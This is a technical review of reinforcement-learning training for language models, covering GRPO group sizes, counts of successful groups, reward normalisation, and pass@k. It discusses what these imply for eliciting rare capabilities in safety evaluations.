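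*DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to decide which tasks are too hard to train on. If a developer tolerates a share τ of groups with no success, the hardest acceptable task has p of about 1 − τ^(1/G), which is 31% for groups of eight and a τ of 5%. The same 31% is also the 95% upper bound on p after eight straight failures.

Groups often give no learning signal because their samples all succeed or all fail. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) found that most groups of eight had either no successes or eight. If training also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, the weights will still change after such a group, but that change contains no information about how to succeed.

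### A puzzle with a key and a hammer

To find out what this does to a rare skill, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a text game in which they could set the rarity. The player has to leave a room, but obstacles such as a locked chest block the exit. Each obstacle has two tools beside it, for example a key and a hammer. On a normal chest the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does, while on a changed chest only the hammer works. A failed key produces the response "nothing" on either chest, so the player can't tell bad luck from a changed chest.

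If 5% of chests have changed, the probability that a particular one has changed after the key has failed k times is

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 · 0.2^k)

This is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one try left, the key works with probability 0.8 · (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. The best strategy is therefore to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

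Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on nine million of these games and no other text. A scripted player played the games, following the probabilities above. To make the switch rare, the researchers replaced this player in most games with one that keeps trying the key until the key has failed four times. Depending on the mixture, the frequency of the switch after two failures in the training text ranged from one in 23 decisions to one in 23,000. The late-switching player handled the obstacles for all 39 rules in the game, so the general habit of switching early was as rare as the switch on any one chest.

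They then trained the models with GRPO for 200 steps of 512 attempts each, 102,400 in all. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the model left the room within a limit of four to seven moves. They tested nine of the rules and said a run "took off" if the probability of switching after two or three failures rose by more than five percentage points on more than half of those rules.

When the original player had played all the games, training reduced premature switching and increased switching when it was warranted. For a rule that changes 5% of the time, the probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure, which is too soon to switch, and rose from 56% to 77% after two.

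When switching was rare, runs nearly always learned to switch on either all nine rules or none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it on none, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. Switching became common in 21 of the 30 runs at the highest rate, one in 23 decisions, but in none of the 90 runs at rates of one in 232 or lower.

In the runs that improved sharply, the model learned a general rule of trying the other tool after repeated failure. In one of these runs, it never tried the other tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. A model can therefore gain a capability on a task where it never succeeded in training, as long as successes on other tasks taught the same skill.

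In the runs at the rarest levels, training cut the base model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. Most chests were normal, so the key kept earning rewards, and each reward for the key made the hammer a little less likely. In such a case, an evaluator who tests the model only after training will find a rare skill even rarer than it was in the base model.

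### Counting the groups that succeed

Whether a run takes off looks like chance, but Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict the odds from the base model. For each task i, they worked out q, the probability that one attempt switches at the right moment and then wins. If the run shows every task r times to groups of G attempts, the expected number of successful groups is

D = Σᵢ r · (1 − (1 − qᵢ)^G)

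The term in brackets is the formula for pass@k with k equal to G, so D is the number of groups in the run multiplied by the model's average pass@G, counting only successes by the new behaviour. Pass@k, which evaluators already measure, is therefore also relevant to training.

Across the 400 runs that started from a base model, they fitted the curve

P(take-off) = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 · log₁₀ D))

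which gives about a 10% chance of take-off when D is 10, an even chance at 35 and 90% at 80. They tested the count by changing one part of the training at a time.

| Test | Variants | Runs or seeds that took off |
|---|---|---|
| Same 102,400 attempts, different group sizes | 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts per group | 9, 9, 3 and 1 of 10 |
| 400 tasks with groups of 256 | Each task shown once or eight times | 1 and 10 of 10 |
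| Same number of groups of 4, fewer tasks | Each task shown 1, 4, 8, 32 and 64 times | 6, 6, 8, 10 and 10 of 10 |
| Switch in one of 232 decisions | Four and eight times the usual budget | 15 of 20 in total |
| Same budget split into fresh starts | 1, 2, 4 and 8 starts from the base model | 9, 7, 5 and 3 of 10 |

The group-size results rule out the number of successful attempts as the explanation, because runs with groups of 4 and 256 found the hammer about equally often. The repeated-task results rule out the number of different tasks, because that explanation implied less than one take-off in ten. Showing 400 tasks eight times required eight times as many attempts as showing them once, so that test doesn't show that repetition works without extra attempts.

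In the test that held the number of groups constant, the count predicted that about six runs in ten would take off however often tasks were repeated, but runs with more repetition did better. The count relies on the base model's success rate, and practice raises that rate during the run. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch had risen sixfold on tasks the model had seen eight times and about 2.5-fold on tasks it hadn't seen. D is therefore an underestimate when tasks are repeated.

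Larger budgets matter most for a safety assessment. At the usual budget, no run learned the switch when it appeared in one of 232 decisions, so someone might have concluded that reinforcement learning couldn't teach it. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, and the curve gives 15.1. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because these runs were probably among the 400 used to fit the curve, though a curve with only two parameters can't be adjusted to match every test. For a switch ten times rarer than that, the curve implies that a run would need about 40 times the usual budget for an even chance of learning it.

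Starting again from the base model discarded any progress a run had made towards its first successes. Continuing a failed run worked in 21 of 30 cases, while starting from the base model worked in 9 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer whose run has stalled therefore has some reason to continue it. For an outside observer, a stalled run is weak evidence that training cannot elicit the capability.

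Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also repeated seven of their tests under twelve changes to the recipe. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted take-off better than the number of attempts or tasks did. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) raised the number of successful groups required two- to threefold, and dividing advantages by the standard deviation raised it about 1.5-fold. Model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters.

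### The same attempts in smaller or larger groups

An invented example shows how the count depends on group size. Suppose a run makes 102,400 attempts, 5% of its tasks can show the new skill, and an attempt at one of those tasks succeeds 1% of the time.

| Attempts per group | Groups in the run | Groups on useful tasks | Chance that such a group succeeds | Expected successful groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
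| 4 | 25,600 | 1,280 | 3.9% | 50 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 320 | 14.9% | 48 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 80 | 47.4% | 38 |
| 256 | 400 | 20 | 92.4% | 18 |

Every row contains about 51 successful attempts on average. In groups of four, nearly every success falls in a different group, so about 50 groups contain one. In groups of 256, only about 18 groups do, with almost three successes in each on average. On the curve from the puzzle study, 50 successful groups would give nearly a 70% chance of take-off, and 18 would give a little over 20%. These figures are only an illustration, and the threshold of 35 is specific to that study's small world and training recipe.

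If the success rate is 0.1% instead, groups of four give about 5.1 successful groups and groups of 256 give about 4.5. Group size makes little difference because even a group of 256 contains only about a quarter of a success on average, so successes rarely share a group. The total number of attempts matters much more. Reaching 35 successful groups of four would take about 35,000 attempts.

At a fixed budget, smaller groups always produce more groups that contain a success, because doubling G halves the number of groups but less than doubles pass@G. By this measure alone, groups of two would be best. Developers nevertheless use larger groups, mainly because the number of such groups doesn't measure the quality of each update.

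### How larger groups reduce noise

A successful attempt contains the step that made it work, but also a great deal of accidental wording, and GRPO reinforces all of it. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, derive how the number of successes affects this noise. Each attempt contributes a direction in which to move the weights. Let Δ be the distance between the average directions of successes and failures, and let V₁ and V₀ be the variances of the individual directions around those averages. For a group with k successes, the squared ratio of signal to noise is

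Δ² / (V₁/k + V₀/(G − k))

When a group contains only one success, there are no other successes to average out the accidental features of that attempt. If V₁ and V₀ both equal V, the noise term is 1.33V for one success in a group of four and 1.004V for one success in a group of 256. The 252 extra failures reduce the noise by only about a quarter, whereas a second success in the larger group would nearly halve it.

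A larger group is therefore less noisy mainly because it tends to contain more successes. With a fixed sampling budget, however, larger groups mean fewer groups. Averaging the updates from eight groups with one success each also cuts the noise by a factor of eight, if all eight successes would change the model in the same way. This is roughly true for groups on the same task, but for groups on different tasks it is true only if the tasks share a skill.

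Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, prove a limit that applies before any grouping. They consider the basic method that multiplies each direction by the raw reward, so that failures contribute nothing. Pick any direction in the space of weights, and let X be the contribution of a successful attempt along it. Over all attempts, the mean contribution is p · E[X] and the root mean square is √(p · E[X²]), where E stands for the average over successful attempts. Their ratio is

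√p · |E[X]| / √E[X²] ≤ √p

because the size of an average never exceeds the root mean square. For p = 0.1%, the signal from one attempt is at most 3.2% of the noise. Averaging n attempts improves the ratio by a factor of √n, so an update needs on the order of 1/p attempts, here about 1,000, before its direction becomes reliable. The bound doesn't require those 1,000 attempts to be in the same group. It supports a large total number of attempts per update, which a developer can reach with many small groups or a few large ones.

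Song and colleagues also show that subtracting the group's own mean multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. This shrinks the update by 25% for groups of four and 0.4% for groups of 256. The reduction is usually harmless because an optimiser can compensate for a constant factor.

These formulas make the advantage of small groups in the puzzle study harder to explain. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that a second success adds little because the group's update already favours the hammer. But in their version of GRPO, the update from a group with k successes has a weight of k(G − k)/G. For groups of 256, that is about 1.0 for one success and 2.0 for two, so the second success should add almost as much as the first.

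Part of the answer may be the optimiser, which rescales updates and so weakens the effect of a large one. But with an optimiser that doesn't rescale, the number of groups was still a better predictor than the number of attempts. Timing may also matter. A batch of 512 attempts contains only two groups of 256, so about 90% of steps had no changed chest, and the model learned only from normal ones in those steps. The pattern is well supported within that world, but it isn't fully explained.

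### What happens in full-size models

The models in the puzzle study had at most 85 million parameters. The games used an artificial language of 108 tokens, and none of the tasks was dangerous. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried OLMo-3-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, but it won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it replied with invalid actions, so they couldn't train it on the games. The study therefore doesn't show whether 35 successful groups would be enough, or necessary, for a model of that size.

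The count would also be harder to measure. In the game, the switch could be scored directly from the model's probabilities, even when it was as rare as one in 100,000 decisions. For a long task in a real computer environment, a developer would have to estimate pass@G from samples, and that estimate is uncertain when successes are rare.

The most extensive evidence from larger models favours larger groups. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours to train three models with four to eight billion parameters on mathematics problems. They held the number of problems per step at 32 and varied the group size, so for the same total number of attempts, a larger group meant fewer steps. Small groups improved quickly and then levelled off, while larger ones improved for longer. The best group size therefore rose with the total number of attempts until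 it reached a limit, and groups of up to 2,048 attempts did no better than groups of 512.

One of the problem sets used by Cheng and colleagues contained only problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved at most once in 16 attempts. The best group size again rose with the budget, though it levelled off earlier. Larger groups mainly increased the number of these problems that the model could solve at all, which the researchers attribute to finding rare successes. On easier problems, larger groups mainly helped the model solve more reliably what it could already solve.

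*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern after comparing group sizes from 4 to 128 with a fixed sampling budget of 1,024. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the best size was usually 64, and it rose to 128 with larger budgets. The best size was smaller on a set of school arithmetic problems.

These results conflict less with the puzzle study than they seem to. In the invented example above, ten times as many attempts would produce about 500 successful groups of four or 185 groups of 256. Both are far above the threshold, so successful groups are no longer scarce and cleaner updates may matter more. The comparisons also differ, because larger groups in the puzzle study meant fewer tasks in each step. Cheng and colleagues' main comparison kept the number of problems per step the same, used a larger batch, and raised the learning rate to suit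 it.

The puzzle also differs from mathematics in that every successful group reinforced the same habit, so successes on many tasks combined to strengthen it. Mathematics problems need various methods, and an update that helps with one problem can worsen performance on another. Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups reduced this interference.

Many small groups therefore work better when the budget is tight, the tasks share a skill, and a large group would often contain several successes. Larger groups work better when successes are already plentiful, or when each task needs its own solution and a noisy update would damage the others. If the success rate is far below 1/G for every group size G the developer is considering, group size has little effect on how many groups contain a success, and the developer needs more attempts or a way to raise the success rate.

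Cheng and colleagues also found that, with a fixed number of attempts per step, it was best to use more problems at low budgets and larger groups at high budgets. On hard problems, though, the best choice depended on how they measured performance.

### Runs with too few successes

There is less direct evidence that full-size models stall and then suddenly improve. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe mathematics problems that stay unsolved for many steps before a model suddenly solves them. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps, with groups of eight, and replayed part of the training twice from the same checkpoint. They counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. In one replay, 120 unsolved problems became solved, but 116 solved ones became unsolved. In the other, about 118 became solved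 and about 103 became unsolved.

Most of these changes could be chance. A problem with a constant 1% success rate has a 53% chance of producing no successes in 64 attempts, so its label would change about half the time between two tests even if the model learned nothing. Results on a separate set of very hard problems are better evidence of learning. Of 134 that were unsolved at first, about 12 became solved in one replay and 8 in the other, while about 5 became unsolved in each. A sudden first success in a training log may reflect a real change in p or a lucky group, and only repeated attempts at that checkpoint can show which.

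Li and colleagues encountered this shortage of successes more directly when they planted errors in the partial solutions of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and trained the models to recover. At first the models almost always followed the planted error, so most groups would have contained no successes. The researchers chose to raise the success rate rather than use larger groups, which would have required much more compute. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) similarly recommends first checking whether the model can solve the task at all if the solve rate stays flat. This advice is a rule of thumb from smaller projects rather than a controlled result.

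One common way to deal with groups that give no training signal is to move attempts to tasks where they are more useful. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example in which an easier question gets four attempts and a harder one gets 12, instead of eight each. If the harder question has a success rate of 5%, this raises the chance of at least one success from 34% to 46%. If the success rate is 0.1%, the chance rises only from 0.8% to 1.2%.

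*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) tests a method that makes a few pilot attempts at each task and continues only where they look informative. With large groups, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many attempts to reach the same accuracy. But eight pilot attempts at a task with a 0.1% success rate will all fail 99% of the time. A developer who drops every task whose pilot attempts all fail saves money but makes training much less likely to pick up a rare capability. The final model may then show little of a capability that longer training on the same tasks would have brought out.

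Zhu and colleagues try to learn from groups in which every attempt fails. Their method penalizes some attempts more than others, with larger penalties when the model was unusually uncertain near the start. They had found this early uncertainty more often in failures on problems that the model later solved. The method raised pass@256 by 10.0 and 6.6 points on two years of the AIME competition. Each year has only 30 problems, so the gains amount to about three and two problems. These gains suggest that some training methods can learn from a group without successes, but they are too small to show how much.

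Another remedy, used by Luo and colleagues, is to store correct solutions and use them as examples in later steps when a new group contains none. Their full method beat GRPO by 13.5 percentage points on a test of tool use with an eight-billion-parameter model. It also included several other changes, so the stored solutions may account for only part of the gain.

Hints can change the odds far more than a new division of the attempts. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a method that makes K unguided attempts and, if they all fail, adds H revisions with a hint. If each revision succeeds with probability s, the chance of finding at least one success is

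1 − (1 − p)^K · (1 − s)^H

If unguided attempts succeed with probability p = 0.1% and guided attempts with probability s = 10%, a group with eight of each has a 57% chance of containing at least one success. A group of sixteen unguided attempts has a 1.6% chance. In the paper's simulation, GRPO without hints learned the easy problems but made no progress on the hard ones.

A developer with good hints can therefore train a model on tasks even when the expected number of groups containing a success, calculated from attempts without hints, is close to zero. An outsider with the model's weights and a few worked solutions can do the same, so a low expected number without hints is poor evidence that such a person couldn't train the capability into the model.

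## What dividing rewards by their spread does to rare successes

Once a group contains a success, the size of the update depends on how the developer scales the rewards. The original GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Several later methods drop or change this step, and researchers disagree about whether it helps on tasks that a model rarely solves.

### The advantage of a lone success

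Suppose that k of the G attempts in a group succeed. The mean reward is k/G, so each success lies 1 − k/G above the mean and each failure lies k/G below it. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

σ² = [k(1 − k/G)² + (G − k)(k/G)²] / G = k(G − k) / G²

The standard deviation is therefore σ = √(k(G − k)) / G. If only one attempt succeeds, σ is √(G − 1)/G. The advantage of that success is (G − 1)/G without division, and with division it becomes

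[(G − 1)/G] / [√(G − 1)/G] = √(G − 1)

Dividing by the spread raises the advantage of a lone success from 0.88 to 2.65 in a group of eight, and from 0.98 to 7.9 in a group of 64. The divided advantage keeps growing with the size of the group, whereas the undivided one can never exceed 1, however rare the success.

Dividing by the spread gives more weight to rare failures as well as rare successes. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if r is the share of the group that succeeds, the divided advantage is √((1 − r)/r) for a success and −√(r/(1 − r)) for a failure. When a model has almost mastered a task and succeeds in seven of eight attempts, the one failure has an advantage of −2.65.

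### The size of the update

An advantage of 7.9 sounds like a large effect, but GRPO averages over all the attempts in a group, and a lone success is only one of 64. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how much of the effect remains. Write s₊ for the average of ∇ log P over the k successful attempts and s₋ for its average over the G − k failures. Without division, the group's average update is

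(1/G) · [k(1 − k/G) · s₊ − (G − k)(k/G) · s₋] = [k(G − k)/G²] · (s₊ − s₋) = σ² · (s₊ − s₋)

Dividing every advantage by σ turns this into σ · (s₊ − s₋). The division changes the length of the update but not its direction, which is still from failures towards successes. It therefore has the same effect within a single group as changing the learning rate, but it also changes the balance between groups in the same batch.

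σ is largest, at 0.5, when a group is evenly split. In a group of 64 with one success, σ is √63/64, or 0.124, which is 25% of that maximum, and σ² is 0.0154, which is 6% of the 0.25 that an even split gives. The table compares a lone success with an even split in the same way for other group sizes, assuming that s₊ and s₋ are equally far apart in both groups.

| Attempts per group | Advantage without division | Advantage with division | Update relative to an even split, without division | Update relative to an even split, with division |
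|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 75% | 87% |
| 8 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 44% | 66% |
| 64 | 0.98 | 7.94 | 6% | 25% |
| 256 | 1.00 | 15.97 | 1.6% | 12% |

So even with division, a lone success moves the model less than an even split. The eightfold rise in the lone success's advantage at G = 64 also overstates the benefit, because division doubles the advantages in an evenly split group too, from 0.5 to 1, and a higher learning rate could do that for every group. Relative to the split group, the lone success gains a factor of four at G = 64 and only about 15% in groups of four.

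When successes are rare, division also makes the average update grow faster with group size. If p is far below 1/G, a group with any successes nearly always has just one, and the average update from the task has a weight of about p√(G − 1) with division and p(G − 1)/G without it. Going from groups of eight to groups of 64 therefore triples the average weight with division but raises it by only about 12% without it. But division scales the noise in a group's update equally, so it doesn't make the update's direction more reliable.

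The identity is exact for any group size and any network, provided that rewards are 0 or 1 and the model hasn't changed since it made the attempts. It leaves out other parts of training, such as limits on the size of each update.

### From the success rate to its arcsine

Division also changes the quantity that training increases. To see how, let the group grow so large that k/G approaches p, and let S₊ and S₋ be the true averages of ∇ log P over successes and failures. The probabilities of all possible attempts always add up to 1, so ∇ log P averages to zero over all attempts:

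p · S₊ + (1 − p) · S₋ = 0

The gradient of the success rate itself, ∇p, equals p · S₊. Combining the two equations gives

∇p = p(1 − p) · (S₊ − S₋)

In a large group σ² approaches p(1 − p), so the update without division follows ∇p and simply raises the success rate. The update with division follows

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2 arcsin(√p)]

because the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Bay and Yearick credit earlier work with this result. Statisticians have used the arcsine transform since the 1930s because it makes the noise in an observed proportion roughly the same at every p.

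Both objectives are highest when the model solves every task every time, but they give different weights to improvements along the way. Raising p from 0.1% to 1% and raising it from 50% to 50.9% both add 0.9 percentage points to the success rate. On the arcsine scale, the improvement on the hard task is worth 0.137 and the one on the easier task is worth 0.018, about an eighth as much.

Real groups are too small to produce most of this extra weight. In the limit of large groups, division gives a task with p = 0.1% about 16 times as much extra weight as a task with p = 50%. With groups of 64 the factor is about 3.9, and with groups of eight it is about 1.4. A group of eight that contains a success has an observed success rate of at least 12.5%, so σ never gets near its true value of 3.2%. Even without division, the mean of a hard task's group exceeds the task's true success rate whenever the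 group contains a success, so the advantage of that success is too low. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) concludes that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but does not remove it.

Bay and Yearick calculate how many attempts a group needs for its average update to reach 95% of the large-group value. A task with p = 50% needs 11 attempts, and one with p = 5% needs 69. Their approximate formula, 1/(8εp(1 − p)), where ε is the tolerated shortfall, gives about 2,500 attempts for p = 0.1%, but they warn that it underestimates the number needed for very hard tasks.

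### Reasons for keeping or dropping the division

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") that leaves out the division. They argue that the division does not appear in a standard derivation of the update from the goal of maximising average reward. Dividing by each task's own σ gives extra weight to very easy or very hard tasks, which they call a difficulty bias.

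*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adds that dividing by a small σ can make gradients unstable. With rewards of 0 and 1, the damage is limited because no advantage can exceed √(G − 1). Graded rewards are more of a problem. If seven attempts score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, division gives the 0.51 attempt an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone success among seven failures, even if the difference is only noise in the judge's scoring.

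A developer who wants the best average score has reason to avoid the difficulty bias, but someone who wants to know the most a model can learn to do may welcome the extra weight on hard tasks. Bay and Yearick accept that the bias can help for that purpose. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) goes further, with a method that deliberately amplifies the advantage of rare correct answers on hard problems.

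*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the division but discards every silent group and draws more tasks until the batch is full. The paper's reason is that silent groups shrink the batch's update and make it noisier, and that there are more of them as the model masters more tasks. Adding the filter raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42 to 50, a gain of between two and three problems. The filter was the last of five additions to the recipe, so the gain might not appear without the other four.

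The filter does little for rare successes. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that, with a fixed group size, the filter discards mostly hard tasks, which biases training towards tasks of middling difficulty. At G = 16, it discards 98.4% of the groups for a task with p = 0.1%. The remaining 1.6% contain a success and stay in the batch, so the filter throws no successes away, but it finds new ones only by sampling more attempts. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, with groups of eight, the filter required more sampling but did not improve accuracy. The paper suggests that the filter may remove the correct answers to a problem and leave the wrong ones, but DAPO's published rule removes whole groups, so the experiment may have tested something different.

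Another option is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Liu and colleagues note that normalisation in reinforcement learning usually covers a whole batch. Every group then has the same divisor, so the balance between groups is the same as without division, but the scale changes from one batch to the next. In a batch of 64 groups of eight with only one success, the advantage of that success is about 21. If 32 of the other groups are instead evenly split between successes and failures, it is about 2.5. Batch scaling therefore amplifies a rare success most when the batch contains little else to learn from, and it amplifies a verifier's mistake just as much.

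| Method | Treatment of the standard deviation | Weight of a group's update | Lone success relative to an even split, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Divides by the group's σ | σ | 25% |
| Dr. GRPO | No division | σ² | 6% |
| DAPO | Divides by σ and replaces groups with σ = 0 | σ | 25% |
| Batch normalisation | Divides by the batch's standard deviation, S | σ²/S | 6% |

A small experiment outside language models shows that batch scaling can make training less reliable. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a grid world, with small extra rewards for satisfying artificial needs. When the needs grew quickly, 11 of 20 runs solved the task with normalisation over small batches, and all 20 did without it. When the needs grew slowly, all 20 runs succeeded with or without normalisation. The extra rewards make this a different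 problem from a lone success among failures, so the result suggests only that the choice can matter.

### Evidence that division helps on hard tasks

Bay and Yearick used their formulas to calculate how the total weight of the updates would be distributed across Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that includes Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each. Dividing rewards by their spread would raise the share for problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. The share for problems between 40% and 60% would fall from 22.8% to 17.5%.

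These figures assume very large groups. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, division raised the share of the extreme problems from 14.3% to 17.0%, a much smaller shift. The extreme problems also include ones the model nearly always solves, so only part of the extra weight goes to rare successes.

The model failed all 64 attempts on each of roughly 8,600 problems, or 4.0% of the total. Bay and Yearick treat these problems as having a success probability of zero, so that no group size could help. But 64 failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 4.6% at 95% confidence. The model may solve some of these problems once in a few hundred attempts, yet the calculation gives them no weight under any method.

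The simulated run followed 6,000 tasks for 150 steps, with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. The hardest quarter of the tasks reached an average success rate of 99% when rewards were divided by their spread and 88% when they were not. A version that replaced silent groups was faster still, but needed 3.5 times as many attempts. Most of the extra attempts went to extreme tasks, which suggests that the simulation redrew groups for the same task, whereas DAPO moves on to other tasks. If so, the result overstates how well DAPO's filter works for hard tasks.

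Division has a real advantage in this simulation, but the result is hard to carry over to a language model. Each simulated task had its own single adjustable number, so an update for one task couldn't affect another. Division also at least doubles the size of every update, so unless Bay and Yearick lowered the learning rate to compensate, part of the advantage comes from faster training.

The result for the hardest tasks also depends on the starting success rate the simulation gave to problems with no recorded success. These problems make up 4.0% of Big-Math and so about 16% of the hardest quarter. If they had started at exactly zero, they would have stayed there, and the quarter's average could not have passed about 84%. The simulation must therefore have given them some chance of success.

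### Evidence that division slows learning

In the key-and-hammer puzzle, however, where small language models had to learn a rare change of tools, dividing rewards by their spread made learning harder. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues usually left out the division. When they added it, the number of successful groups needed for take-off rose 1.5-fold. On their curve, that would lower a run's chance of take-off from 50% to about 30%.

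This result may depend on the other training settings. A strong penalty for drifting from the base model also raised the requirement about 1.5-fold when used alone, but with both the penalty and the division, the requirement was about the same as with neither. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues don't explain why.

Several differences between the two studies could account for the disagreement. The puzzle models shared all their weights across tasks, so a poorly directed update from a lone success could disturb everything else the model had learned. Their training also used an optimiser that rescales updates, which removes most of the benefit of longer steps. The tests of division used groups of either four or 256 attempts. In a group of four, division hardly raises the relative weight of a lone success, so dividing could help little there.

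Division may also have slowed the learning of the switch by giving extra weight to rare failures. Because the key usually opened a normal chest, many groups contained only a few failures, and an attempt that switched to the hammer on a normal chest could be one of them. The rare success with the hammer on a changed chest gets extra weight too, but normal chests were 19 times as common. Nobody has tested this explanation.

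The studies also measured different things. Bay and Yearick measured how much hard tasks had improved after a fixed number of steps, while Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured how many successful groups a run needed before the model learned a general habit. Dividing rewards by their spread could speed up improvement on separate hard tasks and still delay a skill that many tasks share. The puzzle seems the closer comparison for dangerous capabilities, since a skill such as finding software flaws would serve many tasks, but the puzzle study used far smaller models than the ones developers test.

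### Comparisons in larger models

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Dr. GRPO was about as accurate on mathematics and produced shorter wrong answers. But it removes both the division by the standard deviation and the division of each attempt's contribution by its length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the standard deviation. Dividing by length also affects rare successes. If one success takes 10,000 tokens and another takes 1,000, each token of the longer one gets a tenth of the weight.

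*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Removing only the division by spread raised the results of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 0.06 on average. But the task was to express uncertainty accurately, and the test did not measure rare successes.

Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics using ordinary GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread. Easy questions soon stopped contributing to the updates, while the model improved slowly on hard ones and left many unsolved. They had no run without division for comparison, but the result shows that division alone doesn't make hard questions easy to learn. They attribute the slow progress mainly to the difficulty of finding a first success in a small group of sampled answers.

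They also point to clipping, a limit that full-size recipes commonly place on each update. When a developer makes several updates from one batch, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by about 20%. As *DAPO* explains, a token with a probability of 1% can then rise only to about 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to nearly 100%. DAPO loosens the limit to 28% for this reason. If the key step in a rare success depends on one token with a probability of 0.1%, raising it to 50% takes at least 35 batches with such a success under the 20% limit and 26 under the looser one. A larger advantage makes the probability reach the limit sooner but doesn't change the limit. The puzzle models were updated once per batch, so clipping didn't affect their results, and Bay and Yearick's formulas don't include it.

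This evidence is too limited to show whether division helps or hinders a large model learning a rare skill. Bay and Yearick propose a full training run that records silent groups and the weight of updates at each level of difficulty. To settle the question, the run would also need equally well-tuned learning rates with and without division, and tasks whose low success rates researchers had already measured with thousands of attempts.

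### Groups in which every attempt fails

A group without a success has advantages of 0 before any scaling, and none of these choices changes that. Dividing by σ would mean dividing 0 by 0, so programmers add a small constant to the divisor, which makes the result 0. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation also gives 0.

When all eight attempts in a group fail, a developer can still force an update by comparing rewards with a fixed number instead of the group's mean. With a reference of 0.5, each failure has an advantage of −0.5, and training makes all eight less likely. On average this moves the model slightly towards successes, because S₋ = −[p/(1 − p)] · S₊. But the factor p/(1 − p) is only 0.001 when p is 0.1%, and it is zero when p is zero. The random differences between the eight failures are far larger than this average effect, and multiplying the update enlarges both equally.

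Rewards designed for success in any of k attempts run into the same limit when they use only the verifier's marks.

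## Whether training widens or narrows what many attempts can reach

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually raises a model's score on a single attempt. But it may lower the share of tasks the model can solve at least once in hundreds of attempts, which matters more to an evaluator looking for rare successes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models overtake their RL-trained versions when both get enough attempts. Other researchers have disputed how general this result is and whether better training can avoid it.

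### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They made 128 attempts at each problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on two sets of competition problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models improved more with additional attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME competition, one trained model led by nearly 30 percentage points at one attempt but fell behind when the number of attempts was large.

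They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 hard mathematics problems, using GRPO with groups of eight, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
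| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain at one attempt on the test problems came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the loss at 256 attempts came after that.

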